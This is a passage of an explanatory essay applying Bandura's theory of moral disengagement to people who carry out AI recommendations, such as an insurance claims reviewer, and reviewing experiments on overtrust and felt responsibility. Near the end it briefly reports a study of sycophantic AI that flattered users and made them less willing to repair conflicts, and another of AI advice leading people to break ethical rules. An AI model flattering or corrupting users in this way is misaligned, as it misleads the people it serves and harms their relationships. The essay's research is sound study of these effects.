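# How AI recommendations lead people to carry out harmful decisions without feeling responsible

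## Operators, AI recommendations and the theory of moral disengagement

Insurers, welfare agencies, employers and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend decisions about people, such as denying a claim, sending a debt notice or striking a target. In many cases, the recommendation takes effect only when a person, such as an employee or a soldier, approves it or carries it out. This person is the operator. Some recommendations are mistaken, and some do harm even when they follow policy exactly, so preventing harm depends a good deal on whether the operator considers if acting on the recommendation is right.

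Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, proposed one of the best-known explanations of how ordinary people do harm without condemning themselves. He called it moral disengagement, meaning the ways people switch off self-condemnation while keeping their moral standards. He developed the theory from cases involving soldiers, executioners and tobacco companies. It also applies quite well to operators who act on AI recommendations, though with one large gap and one unresolved dispute about the evidence.

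### The operator's position

In a hypothetical case, the managers of a health insurer decide to spend less on long stays in rehabilitation clinics. A software firm supplies a model, trained on past claims, that predicts how many days a patient with a given diagnosis should need. A claims reviewer at the insurer opens the file of a 78-year-old man with a broken hip, whose clinic has asked for three more weeks. Her screen shows the word "deny", a confidence score, and a one-line explanation that the stay exceeds the expected length. She can accept the recommendation with one click, but overriding it requires a written justification, and she has forty more files waiting. She accepts it, and the man is sent home before he can climb the stairs there.

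The managers who set the policy never meet the patient, and the reviewer knows him only from a summary on a screen. The AI system is an intermediary both between the managers and the reviewer who carries out their policy, and between the reviewer and the patient her click affects.

*The Technology of Outrage* (2024), an essay on why biased AI makes people angry, describes how people in organisations are moving from making decisions based on their own expertise to affirming what a program recommends. The essay points out that conscience is part of what makes a person spend time on a decision with moral weight, and that a program has none. Those who run such systems can then escape guilt by "inaptly placing the moral burden on the program". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating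 to a machine than to another person.

Responsibility is misplaced when people assign it to a program, because nobody can hold a program to account. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sinks" for the result of treating a digital system as a moral agent. On this view, responsibility must ultimately rest with people, but AI systems still change how they understand and divide it. Bandura's theory of moral disengagement helps explain the part of that change that happens in the operator's mind.

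### Self-sanctions and the eight mechanisms

According to Bandura (1999) in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, people acquire moral standards as they grow up, then monitor their own conduct and compare it with those standards and their circumstances. They reward or punish themselves with self-respect or self-condemnation. People anticipate these self-sanctions, so the reviewer who knows she would be ashamed of sending a helpless man home hesitates before she clicks. In this account, conscience can also lead her to ring the clinic or write the override, even when doing so is to her disadvantage.

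But moral standards affect behavior only when something activates them. Bandura uses this to explain how the same person can act scrupulously in one setting and harmfully in another without a change of values. He lists eight mechanisms that keep the standards inactive and groups them by what they act on.

Three of Bandura's mechanisms change how people see the harmful conduct itself. Moral justification presents the harm as serving a worthy end. Bandura's main example is the soldier, whom an army makes willing to kill by redefining the morality of killing, without changing his personality or standards. The reviewer might tell herself that each week she denies keeps premiums affordable for everybody else. Euphemistic labelling describes harm in mild or technical words, as when bombing crews speak of "servicing the target" or the reviewer "closes an episode of care". Advantageous comparison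 sets the act beside something worse, as when she recalls a rival insurer that refuses such stays outright. Bandura thinks these three together make the most powerful set because they can both quiet self-censure and let a person take pride in the work.

In displacement of responsibility, people treat their own act as the doing of an authority. Bandura cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the experimenter took responsibility for what participants did. The reviewer can instead point to a machine and say that the system denied the claim. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when many people are involved or when work is divided, since people who each perform a small, harmless-looking task focus on doing it efficiently. The reviewer may reason that the modellers, the medical director and the appeals office all had a part in the denial, and that she contributed only one click.

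People disengage from the consequences of their actions by ignoring, minimising or disbelieving the harm they do. This is easier when the suffering is out of sight and comes later. The reviewer never hears that the man fell in his hallway. Bandura adds that disengagement comes most easily to intermediaries in a chain of command, who neither make the decision nor face its result. An operator who approves a recommendation at a desk is close to that position, even if the job description calls for judgement.

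Two mechanisms of moral disengagement change how people see the victim. Dehumanisation strips the victim of human qualities, and reducing someone to a member number and a risk category partly does this, even without hostility. Attribution of blame treats the harm as the victim's own fault, as when a reviewer supposes that a patient skipped his exercises.

A disengaged operator may still be diligent. Bandura distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, and argues that the most useful functionaries have a strong sense of duty but very little sense of accountability. Someone who felt neither would work only under supervision. So the reviewer may be punctual, accurate and proud of her clearance rate, and still feel that what happens to patients is not her responsibility.

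The reviewer does not need to invent the excuses herself, either. In *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017), Bandura applied the eight mechanisms to drone strikes and argued that much disengagement is built into an organisation's hierarchy. The insurer chose the words on the reviewer's screen and divided up the work before she arrived. She only has to get used to it, which Bandura expects to happen gradually. His 1999 paper describes a prison guard who took part in 126 executions by strapping the prisoners' legs to the chair. At first he thought about it after he got home, but eventually "it was just another job".

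However, nearly half of the drone crews in the figures Bandura cites reported high stress, even though they kill from a great distance and through technology. The US Air Force blamed the workload. Bandura thought it more likely that the crews suffered because their cameras showed them the dead in close-up, including women and children. If he is right, distance alone does not protect operators from self-condemnation. Their reaction would depend on how much of the harm their equipment shows them, and the reviewer's screen shows almost none of it.

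### Two reasons to comply

The most obvious reason an operator follows a recommendation is that she thinks it is correct, and none of the eight mechanisms covers this. A reviewer who believes the model predicts recovery better than she can may accept "deny" without any moral disengagement. Another reviewer may doubt the model and accept anyway because she feels that the outcome is not her doing, and the log shows the same click for both.

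A simple rule separates the two cases. It is an expository device and makes no claim about how anyone actually calculates. The operator complies if

B > r(1 − p)H

where B is the benefit to her of complying (time saved, no override to justify), p is her belief, as a probability, that the recommendation is right, and H is the harm she thinks will follow if it is wrong. The product (1 − p)H is then the harm she expects. The factor r, between 0 and 1, is the share of that harm she feels to be hers. At r = 1 she feels all of it, and at r = 0 she complies for any benefit at all, however bad she believes the recommendation to be.

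Let B = 10 and H = 100, and suppose the model is in fact right 80 per cent of the time. A reviewer who knows this (p = 0.8) and feels largely responsible (r = 0.8) faces a felt cost of 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16, which exceeds 10, so she refuses. She will comply if her trust in the model rises until p passes 0.875, or if her sense of responsibility falls until r drops below 0.5. The table compares two reviewers, one for each change, with p and r moved past these thresholds to values that give the same felt cost. It then shows how two remedies affect each reviewer.

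| Reviewer | r | p | Felt cost r(1 − p)H | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.80 | 16 | Refuses |
| Trusting | 0.8 | 0.95 | 4 | Complies |
| Trusting, after learning the true accuracy | 0.8 | 0.80 | 16 | Refuses |
| Trusting, after becoming fully answerable | 1.0 | 0.95 | 5 | Complies |
| Detached | 0.2 | 0.80 | 4 | Complies |
| Detached, after learning the true accuracy | 0.2 | 0.80 | 4 | Complies |
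| Detached, after becoming fully answerable | 1.0 | 0.80 | 20 | Refuses |

Telling reviewers how accurate the model is corrects those who trust it too much, but does not help with those who feel detached from the decision, because they already knew the figures. Making reviewers answerable for each denial, for example by putting their names on the letter, works for the detached reviewers but not the trusting ones. An organisation that sees reviewers approve too many of the model's recommendations and responds with training on its error rate may therefore be addressing the wrong problem.

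High trust is a fault only when it exceeds what the system's accuracy justifies. This excess is called overtrust. If the model really had been right 95 per cent of the time, the reviewer who trusted it would have judged it correctly.

Bandura's mechanisms also affect different terms of the rule. Only displacement and diffusion of responsibility lower r. Ignoring the consequences, dehumanising the patient and using mild words for the denial all reduce H, the harm the reviewer perceives, while moral justification adds to B. A reviewer can feel wholly responsible for a denial and still comply because she doesn't know how it affects the patient. The remedy in her case would be to show her those effects.

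In practice, p and r probably move together, because regarding the machine as the expert may lead a person to feel that it is responsible for the result. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from approval rates alone. They have to vary one while holding the other constant, or at least ask operators about each.

### Cause or excuse

Much of the evidence that disengagement leads people to do harm comes from questionnaires, and the main criticism of the theory concerns what they measure. The standard questionnaire comes from *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996). It has 32 items, four for each mechanism, and respondents rate how far they accept various justifications for bad behaviour. Researchers often combine the answers into a single score. *Disengaging from Evil*, a study of antisocial behaviour in adolescents,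 found that the single score fitted its data poorly until the researchers dropped eleven items. Researchers can learn little from such a score about which mechanism is at work, but someone designing an operator's job would want to distinguish displaced responsibility from dehumanisation.

A more serious worry is that the excuse may come after the act. A boy who has hit a classmate may agree afterwards that some people deserve it. He then scores as disengaged, and the score correlates with hitting even though the excuse didn't cause him to hit anyone. Bandura holds that people ordinarily justify harmful conduct to themselves before they engage in it, and that repetition then weakens their remaining self-reproach. He can accept that excuses also follow acts, as long as some come first.

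Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, raise a different objection, that the justification may be a sincere moral judgment rather than an excuse. The questionnaire counts agreement with "It is alright to fight to protect your friends" as disengagement, yet a respondent may sincerely believe that protecting a friend matters more than avoiding a fight. Another study scored people as disengaged for accepting military force that prevents more suffering than it causes. Dahl and Waltzer reply that hardly anyone would risk their self-respect by approving of the D-Day landings. They also note that people who approve of sacrificing one life to save five often remain torn about it, which is hard to explain if they have turned off the principle that the sacrifice violates. The public statements of tobacco executives that Bandura cites are weak evidence that the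 executives felt untroubled, because people defending themselves in public tend to keep their doubts private.

A similar disagreement arose over the drone crews. Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, objected that Bandura had assumed the use of force was illegitimate, when crews from other countries flew in recognised armed conflicts under humanitarian law. Bandura answered in *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017) that people can be morally engaged in a mission and disengaged from the killing it requires. His answer is coherent but makes the theory harder to test, since a sincere belief in the cause no longer counts as evidence against disengagement. The distinction also affects how to argue with the claims reviewer. If she honestly thinks that shorter stays are fair to the other members, reminding her of her personal responsibility will not address her reasons, but discussing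 the insurer's policy will.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, are of limited help in determining whether moral disengagement comes before or after harmful behaviour. *Moral disengagement in youth* covered 157 studies with 118,501 participants and found a significant association between disengagement and transgressive behaviour, but the same association would appear if people made their excuses afterwards.

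Studies that follow the same people over time can better test whether moral disengagement causes harmful behaviour or excuses it afterwards, but their results are mixed. *Moral emotions and moral disengagement*, which followed early adolescents over four waves, found that aggression and disengagement each raised the other. Romera, Ortega-Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Bullying Perpetration, Moral Disengagement and Need for Popularity*, surveyed 3,017 Spanish pupils four times at six-month intervals. Pupils who were more disengaged than their classmates went on to bully more than their classmates did, but those who bullied more did not go on to become more disengaged. This favours the view that disengagement is a cause. But when the researchers compared each pupil with his or her own usual level, neither disengagement nor bullying predicted a later rise in the other. A growing wish to be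 popular did predict increases in both. Perhaps the questionnaire identifies the kind of pupil who bullies, while a motive such as the wish to be popular drives the bullying.

In *The Nature of the Association Between Moral Neutralization and Aggression*, Ribeaud and Eisner (2015) directly tested the causal relationship between aggression and moral neutralization, their umbrella term for moral disengagement and two closely related ideas. They measured both in 1,032 young people at about age 11 and again at about 14. When a young person's neutralization changed, their aggression changed too, so the link does not only reflect differences between people. Neither had any real effect on the other over the two years, but within a single measurement period the estimated effects ran both ways and were equal in size. Ribeaud and Eisner concluded that the two depend closely on each other over short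 spans.

That conclusion fits the theory better than it may seem, because Bandura describes something that happens around the moment of acting, and a survey repeated every six months is poorly suited to detecting it. An operator, for example, settles a file in minutes. But these studies are about bullying among schoolchildren, so they do not directly support the claim that operators make excuses before they act.

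Experiments avoid the problem of order by fixing the conditions before anyone acts. In an experiment published by Bandura and two colleagues in 1975, participants supervised a group of problem solvers and chose how strong an electric shock to give for poor performance. No one actually received a shock. Some supervisors set the level individually and others as a group, and the experimenters described the problem solvers in humanising, neutral or degrading terms. Supervisors chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility or when the description was degrading, and much stronger ones when both conditions applied. Those who decided alone about people described in humanising terms rarely offered justifications for punishment and uniformly disavowed it.

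Here the shared responsibility clearly came before the harm and increased it. It is less certain that it did so by keeping the supervisors from condemning themselves, because the justifications Bandura reports were their reactions to a role they had taken on, and some may have been excuses.

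## Following a recommendation because the machine seems right

The supervisors in Bandura's shock experiment knew that a higher setting meant more pain, so they had a harm to excuse. The claims reviewer who trusts the model expects the man with the broken hip to manage at home, so even if the model is wrong, she sees no harm that she would need to justify.

In moral disengagement, a person doesn't apply a standard that would have condemned the act. Someone who overtrusts the machine does apply her standard, but finds nothing to condemn because she has the facts wrong. She may deserve blame for not checking, but she isn't excusing herself. Researchers therefore have to rule out overtrust, the simpler explanation of a harmful approval, before they call a case moral disengagement.

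Psychologists call overtrust in automated systems automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms of it. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the system is more reliable. It can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner. Making operators more suspicious of every recommendation is therefore not a solution to overtrust.

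### The drone experiments

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow worthless advice from a machine. In the first experiment, 135 participants flew simulated drone missions. The researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and asked them to take the task as seriously as possible. They also explained that letting enemies go would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid causing harm by never firing.

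Each participant played twelve rounds. In each round, eight aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A humanoid robot gave its view, and the participant chose and rated again. The robot then repeated whether it agreed, and the participant either fired a missile or withdrew.

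The robot told participants that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and that the decision was theirs. It didn't actually process the images, but agreed with participants in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. Some participants sat near a physical robot and others faced a projection of it, but both groups followed it equally often.

The second experiment ran online with 423 adults in the United States and three versions of the machine: the animated humanoid, a box with cameras that spoke the same lines, and the same box giving its verdicts as text.

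| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept the identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A decision about killing counts as reversed when it goes against the participant's first identification, such as firing at a place that he or she had first taken to hold civilians. After a disagreement, people in the second experiment were right less than 50 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options. Their first identifications were mostly right, but they reversed two-thirds of them when the machine disagreed. The machine's humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants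 reversed their identifications in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with the text display, which is closest to the reviewer's screen.

It is tempting to call these people gullible, but a little arithmetic makes their behaviour look more reasonable. Suppose a participant thinks her own answer is right with probability c and the robot's with probability q, and treats the two as independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is her is

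c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q]

This probability falls below one half whenever q is greater than c. If c is 0.55, close to the average confidence rating of 55 (though such a rating is only loosely a probability), and she believes the robot is right 70 per cent of the time, then her answer has a 34 per cent chance of being correct and she ought to switch. But the robot was actually right half the time. With q = 0.5, the probability that her answer is correct equals c, so she should keep it. Her only error is overestimating q. Participants' confidence fits this account. In the first experiment, initial confidence was about 66 among those who kept their answer after a disagreement and about 49 among those who switched.

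Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have become suspicious of a robot that disagreed with them half the time. But a participant with the beliefs just described would expect the robot to disagree in 48 per cent of rounds. Nobody told her which answers had been right, so she had little chance of finding out that the robot was guessing.

### Belief in competence or deference to authority

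In both experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their identifications and their decisions about killing. This suggests that they weren't switching just because they felt they should do as the robot said. A soldier can obey an officer he considers incompetent, so if deference explained the reversals, participants' opinion of the robot's ability should have made little difference.

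In the second experiment, participants also rated how good they and the robot were at this particular task, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). On average, they gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85. The further ahead they placed the robot, the more often they switched. Their confidence also rose slightly after a switch, from 50 to 54, and someone who was merely obeying would have no reason to become more confident. In the first experiment, confidence stayed flat.

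A weakness of this evidence is that participants rated the robot after the missions. Someone who has just given way to a machine several times has a motive to call it intelligent, so giving way may have raised the ratings rather than the reverse. The questionnaires on moral disengagement have the same problem. Holbrook and colleagues cautiously conclude that trust in the robot's competence operated "rather than (or in addition to)" other motives to conform.

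A further result suggests that participants still considered the morality of their choices. They changed an identification of "ally" less readily than one of "enemy", so the robot's advice was less likely to persuade them to kill than to hold back. If they had shifted moral responsibility to the robot, they would have had no obvious reason to resist one kind of advice more than the other. However, the surveys that Holbrook and colleagues describe did not measure how responsible participants felt, and some may have both trusted the robot and used its advice to avoid feeling responsible.

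### When operators can check

Operators who can check the advice against something probably reverse their decisions less than about 60 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Each participant compared its wings and tail with a guide, answered within seconds, and then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from an earlier survey in nine countries.

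In the easier rounds, where the visible features settled the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated the shares at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent using a statistical model. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials, though some participants may simply have been sure of their first answer. The cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent), while the public barely distinguished the two.

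Overtrust may depend on what people can verify, which would explain the contrast with the drone experiments. Holbrook's participants could check the recommendation only against their memory of a briefly shown picture. Stakes and expertise may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that suited their field. In several of the others, paid online workers judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

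An experienced claims reviewer might therefore do better than an undergraduate with a robot. But she has minutes for each file and never learns what happened to the patient, so her situation is closer to that of the drone pilots than to that of the cadets with their guide. An accurate model may even make her less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. They also point out that an organisation can order its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the people who wrote the procedure are at fault.

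### Advice on what is right

The drone task had a correct answer, but in other decisions people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. In those cases, "the machine seems right" means that its moral judgment seems right. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of advice in *Robots in the moral loop*, with 62 US military cadets. For three months, 21 of the cadets worked on command-and-control exercises with a human adviser and 41 with a robot adviser. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing the deaths in a fictional war. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill four million.

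The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended, in writing, the option with the fewest total deaths, and 30 of the 62 (48 per cent) changed their answer. The share was almost identical for the human adviser (47.6 per cent) and the robot (48.8 per cent). The same adviser then recommended the opposite, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

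Few cadets said they were just following the adviser, and such statements never exceeded 8 per cent of the explanations. Most justified their decisions by the number of lives saved or the duty to protect civilians. Several disparaged the robot's moral competence, including one who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

Every cadet received advice, however, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds if the researchers had only asked the question three times. Wavering alone probably does not explain the changes, because all those after the second recommendation went in the direction it favoured. But the recommendations also reminded cadets of a consideration, first total deaths and then civilian deaths, and a printed note from no adviser might have had the same effect. The near-identical results for person and robot could mean that cadets trusted both equally or that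 the source hardly mattered. Adding one group that answered repeatedly without advice and another that read the same considerations in an unattributed note would distinguish these possibilities.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, did include people who received no advice. They built two advisers from the language model GPT-4o, one programmed to argue from moral rules and the other from consequences. Participants discussed twenty dilemmas about harming others with one of them and then gave their own verdicts. In ten of the dilemmas the harm served a greater benefit, so the two principles conflicted. In the other ten it brought too little benefit, so both principles condemned it. The standard scoring uses the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the principles agree (A) and when they conflict (C):

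U = A − C and D = C / (1 − U)

U measures how much benefits sway a person, and D measures how firmly that person rejects harm when benefits don't sway them. Someone who rejects 90 per cent of the acts when the principles agree and 50 per cent when they conflict has U = 0.4 and D = 0.83.

Among 274 Americans, those who talked with the rule-based adviser scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher on D than those who answered alone, and those who talked with the consequence-based adviser scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on U. In a separate study of 124 people, the shifts persisted two weeks later, when participants answered without the model. Lyu and colleagues infer that people had absorbed the arguments and were not merely going along with them. However, participants saw the same twenty dilemmas again, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

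If the inference is right, moral disengagement is harder to identify. An operator who has adopted a system's moral view sincerely thinks the harm is justified, so Dahl and Waltzer's objection applies directly to her.

### Whether reasons matter

An experiment at the Russian bank Sberbank came closer to separating belief from outward compliance. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s studies, which tested whether a participant would go along with actors who unanimously gave wrong answers. Their 165 participants judged eighteen dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one person to save five. One group answered alone, and another joined a video call with six actors. The other two groups heard a supposed AI, which was actually an assistant playing recordings of a synthetic voice. One of these groups heard only the AI's answers, while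 the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning for each. In twelve of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave answers that went against common moral norms.

The researchers scored conformity as the average distance from a set of reference answers, and a lower score meant more conformity. The score was 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that gave none. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but the AI that gave no reasons had clearly less influence than either. The paper is unclear about how the reference answers relate to those of the people who answered alone, so it is safer to use the scores to rank the three sources than to measure how far anyone moved.

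Participants also wrote down each answer privately after speaking it. In the human group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, against 2.6 per cent with the reasoning AI and 0.8 per cent with the bare AI. People apparently agreed with the group aloud but kept their own opinion. With the reasoning AI they almost always stood by what they had said, which suggests that it had persuaded those who followed it. One of them said in an interview that the AI had given "something of a hint" but that the decision was their own. The low figure for the bare AI is weaker evidence of persuasion, because participants who ignore an adviser have no reason to write a different answer from the one they spoke.

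*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that giving reasons for advice made no difference to its influence. In May 2023, 1,269 people were asked whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Each person first read a piece of advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human "moral advisor". When ChatGPT argued for pushing, 70 per cent thought it right, and when it argued against, 27 per cent did. When ChatGPT gave its advice without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent. The results were much the same when the advice was attributed to the moral advisor.

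The two experiments differ enough that both results may be correct. Krügel's participants read one recommendation on one hard question, where people may welcome advice either way. Venerina's participants heard a machine contradict ordinary morality a dozen times, and when it gave no reasons, many concluded that it was badly trained.

Krügel and colleagues propose that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, people follow the machine to be rid of the decision, whether or not they believe the machine is right, which is much closer to displacement of responsibility than to overtrust. The participants' ratings also cast doubt on what people say afterwards. Participants who had followed the advice found it more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when the same words came from a moral advisor, although they credited ChatGPT with less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues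 suspect that people were justifying a choice they had already made. The same could be true of the drone pilots who praised their robot's intelligence.

Advice can also promote harm without changing anyone's belief about whether the machine is right. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) found in an experiment with 1,572 people that AI advice led them to break ethical rules for profit, even when they knew it came from an AI. The profit, which is part of B in the rule B > r(1 − p)H, may be enough to explain this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who received flattering AI advice about a personal conflict were less willing to repair it, by 28 per cent when the chat was hypothetical and 10 per cent when it was live. They also trusted the flattering model more. The study suggests that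 such a model seldom prompts users to consider the other person's side. If so, it lowers H, the harm they perceive.

### Measuring belief and responsibility separately

To tell overtrust from disengagement, a study has to record what the operator believes before she acts. In an experiment with claims reviewers, each reviewer could estimate the probability that a recommendation is correct and how much harm a wrong denial would do. She would be paid for accuracy on the probability estimate, so that a convenient answer would cost her money. Right after deciding, but before learning the outcome, she would say how far the result was her own doing. Some reviewers should not be asked these questions, in case answering them changes how people decide.

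The researchers would also have to vary the system's accuracy and let reviewers see how often it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses this type of design. An adviser, either a person or a language model, argues for the correct answer in all or only half of the introductory rounds, and participants receive feedback. Reviewers who follow a recommendation because they think it is correct should follow a poor system less once they have seen it fail.

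The most informative cases are those in which a reviewer approves a denial she thinks is probably wrong, because overtrust cannot explain them. She may still have approved it because she was afraid of her manager or short of time, so researchers need a comparison group that reviews the same files under the same pressure and with the same beliefs about the patient, but without a machine's recommendation. There is evidence that reviewers displaced responsibility onto the machine only if those who had its recommendation feel less responsible and approve more denials as a result.

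A reviewer who wants to avoid a hard decision may talk herself into sincerely trusting the model. Her estimate of how likely it is to be right will then look like ordinary overtrust. Researchers could tell the two apart by also having her estimate the same model's accuracy on closed files, where her answer affects no patient. If she rates the model higher when a patient's place in the clinic depends on her answer, her trust is serving as an excuse to avoid the decision.

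## Placing responsibility on the system

A claims reviewer who doubts the model may approve the denial anyway because she believes the system made the decision. This displacement of responsibility lowers r, the share of the expected harm she feels responsible for. Psychologists measure something close to r either by asking people how responsible or in control they felt, or by testing how they perceive the timing of their own actions. In several experiments with machines, the two methods have produced different results.

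### Ratings and timing

*Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) defines the sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. This experience can be mistaken, since people sometimes feel that they did something they didn't do, or feel no responsibility for something they did. Haggard also distinguishes the experience from the judgment about responsibility that a person may form on reflection. A reviewer who says that the system denied the claim is making such a judgment.

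With an explicit measure, researchers ask people directly how responsible they feel, usually on a rating scale. This addresses what researchers want to know, but people may distort their answers. A cadet may claim more responsibility than he feels because good officers are expected to accept it, and an employee facing an audit may claim less.

The best-known implicit measure is intentional binding, in which people perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when the action feels like their own. In the experiment Haggard describes, participants watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. They then reported where the hand had been at the key press or at the tone. They placed the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than in trials where either occurred alone. This shift disappeared when the participant's movement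 was passive. Most of the experiments below use a simpler version, in which people estimate the whole interval. If a tone comes 500 milliseconds after the press and someone estimates 380, the binding is 120 milliseconds.

Few participants know what a short estimate implies, so they can't easily adjust their answers to look good. But researchers disagree about what binding measures. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper on magicians who steer a spectator's choice of card, cites experiments that found binding between purely mechanical causes and their effects, and others in which passive movements produced as much binding as voluntary ones. Toida argues that binding concerns the link between an action and its outcome, and doesn't show whether the person sees the choice of that action as her own.

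If that is right, the reviewer's binding could be as strong as ever even though she regards the decision as the system's, because her click plainly sends the letter. Binding would then not measure the displacement of responsibility that matters here. It does depend somewhat on who decides, though, since Haggard cites work in which it weakened when someone else coerced the participant.

### An operator with one option

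In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible operators feel as a machine narrows their options. Their 274 participants oversaw an autonomous delivery drone in ten 40-second flight videos. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

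A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, it never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

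Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could choose from two, four or six. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups, so having one alternative increased it about as much as having five. Participants with one action also felt they had contributed less to the crash and had understood it less well.

Participants with one action also decided faster and more accurately than everyone else, as expected, since the AI had left them only the correct action. More surprisingly, participants with two options did no better than those with six. Participants rarely rejected every option. The paper's results list 50 such cases in 2,800 decisions and its discussion gives 44, both under 2 per cent. Participants with one action made 22 of the 50 rejections, and for them rejection was the only way to disagree with the AI.

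The lower ratings may not be displacement, which means giving away responsibility that one really has. Someone with one permitted action and seven seconds to accept it has little control over what follows, so a low rating may be accurate. It is also unclear whether these participants gave responsibility to anyone else. They held the AI's developer about as responsible as the other groups did. The paper's abstract reports the same for the AI itself, although the results section reports a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

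The result for participants with several options is more troubling. They could not have prevented the final crash either, since every action failed, yet they felt more responsible for it, presumably because they thought they had picked the wrong action. Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. Strictly defined, a meaningful choice requires options that lead to different outcomes and enough knowledge and time to prevent harm. Nobody had that in the tenth round, so believing they had a choice was apparently enough to make people feel responsible. An insurer could exploit this by giving its reviewers a second button that changes nothing, and Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

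The claims reviewer does have a second option, which is to override the denial. If she responded like the drone overseers, she would feel about as responsible with two options as with six. But every action took the overseers one click, whereas she has to write a justification for an override while forty files wait. The experiment doesn't show how much effort an alternative can take before people stop seeing it as an option.

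### Cadets with an AI adviser

Support from a machine can also make people say they feel less responsible when it removes none of their options. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) had 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. Each trial showed a grid of 2,500 cells, including 100 grey cells that each stood for ten allies. In two-thirds of the trials, one white cell stood for an enemy. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but could also kill nearby allies, with a probability that fell from 0.5 in the cells next to the enemy to 0.1 five cells away.

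In the morally difficult trials, 10, 20 or 30 allies were within that range. With 30 allies at a probability of 0.1, an attack would lead to three allied deaths on average and holding fire to five, so attacking is better. With 20 allies at a probability of 0.4, an attack would lead to eight, so holding fire is better. Attacking is better in seven of the fifteen combinations, holding fire is better in another seven, and one is a tie. The other trials had either no enemy or no allies at risk, so the right answer was obvious.

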